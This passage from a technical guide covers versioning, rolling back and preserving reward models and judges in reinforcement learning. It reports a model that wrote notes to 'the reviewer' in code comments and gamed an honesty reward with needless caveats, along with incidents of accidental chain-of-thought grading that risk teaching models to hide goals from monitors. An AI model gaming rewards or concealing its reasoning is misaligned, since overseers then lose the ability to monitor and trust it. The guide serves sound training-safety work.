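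Some partial bundles make no sense, such as a new rubric that refers to grades the old judge can't give. In these cases, the record should state that the team tested only the whole bundle, and a rollback should remove all of it.

### Rolling back the scorer and the policy

Restoring an old reward model takes minutes if its record is complete, but it doesn't restore the old policy. Suppose training with version 15 led the policy to end every answer with an apology, and version 14 gives the same score with or without one. Going back to version 14 then creates almost no pressure to drop the apology. Only the KL penalty would push the policy back, and in real runs it is often very weak.

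According to Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview model, in February 2026, during reinforcement learning, the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again. Resuming from the checkpoint without changing the rewards would probably have produced the same habits again.

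To find the right checkpoint, a team needs each checkpoint's full reward history. In this invented example, version 15 turns out to be faulty:

| Checkpoint | Started from | Scorer version | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 411 | 14 | None |
| 413 | 412 | 15 | None |
| 414 | 413 | 14 | None |
| 415 | 412 | 14 | Responses written by 413 |

Checkpoint 414 was trained with the old scorer but inherited the weights of 413. Checkpoint 415 started from a clean model and used the clean scorer, but it was trained to imitate responses from 413. A search for checkpoints that used version 15 would find only 413, though the fault may have affected all three, so the last safe starting point is 412. To make this traceable, the history has to include each checkpoint's parent and the sources of its supervised data. OpenAI's problem with goblin metaphors spread partly through supervised data.

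The team should also restore the critic, optimiser state and normalisation statistics saved with that checkpoint, and delete or rescore any stored rollouts that the faulty version graded. The repaired scorer then becomes version 16, because reusing 14 or 15 would make two different rewards look the same in the logs.

A full rollback discards all the training since the last safe checkpoint, including the useful part. The alternative is to keep the policy and train it on a scorer that penalises the habit, but in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that kept training after a bad round often failed to recover.

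### Tracing a fault through finished models

Some faults are discovered only after a model has shipped, and how much the company can then learn about them depends on its reward records. The best documented cases involve the scorer's inputs. Companies generally try not to grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so may teach the model to hide its thinking.

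*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three such incidents. In the latest, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had gone unnoticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had already exposed the chains of thought in a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point. Anthropic later traced accidental training on chains of thought to several misconfigurations in its environment software, and its new specification for rewards includes technical safeguards against this.

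OpenAI found the same kind of mistake by building an automatic detector and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader was involved in 1.5% of the graded episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores or on how easily others could monitor the model's reasoning. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, which left the monitoring score unchanged, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

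Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern. The remaining doubt is about rare effects. If a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand chains of thought and the grader penalized only those, the averages would barely change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. If a company logged every score with its exact inputs, it could search for those cases directly instead of inferring the effect from averages or doing another training run.

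### Retired judges and the cost of keeping old scorers

Recording which hosted judge produced a reward doesn't keep that judge available. OpenAI's grader documentation lists nine dated models that can act as judges. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for four of them (o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano). Under OpenAI's later schedule, access to o3 ends on 11 December, and access to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini ends on 14 January 2027. The company will also stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January. From mid-January, nobody will be able to reproduce a reward from any of the nine models through the standard interface.

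The last four judges get three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models on the same page. Preview models may get only two weeks. The recommended replacements can change too. For o3, OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Sol. It recommends GPT-6 Luna for all four models that end in January, so a team that averaged scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would end up using the same model for both if it followed the recommendation.

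Prompts can disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompt objects for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move the text into their own code. Keeping a judge prompt in one's own code from the start avoids this risk.

While the old judge still works, a team can do three things to preserve its scale:

- Grade the anchor set several times with the old judge, which records both its standard and its random variation.
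- Grade saved responses from every checkpoint that may later serve as a comparison.
- Grade the same responses with the replacement, and keep both judges' full replies.

After the shutdown, the team can no longer add scores to the old judge's column in the cross-scoring table. It can still regrade old policies with the new judge if it saved their responses.

A scorer with downloadable weights avoids this deadline, and storing it costs little. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. It calls this a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Old scorers are also much cheaper to store than to keep running. A judge with 27 billion parameters takes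 up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing it costs about $1 a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, while renting a single GPU continuously at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month.

It therefore makes sense to keep old scorers in storage and start them only for comparisons. The weights alone may not be enough to reproduce the old scores, since the surrounding software ages and newer hardware can produce slightly different numbers. A team can store the complete software image with the weights, then start each old scorer a few times a year to regrade the anchors. If the grades no longer match the saved ones, the team can look for the cause while people who know the system still work there.
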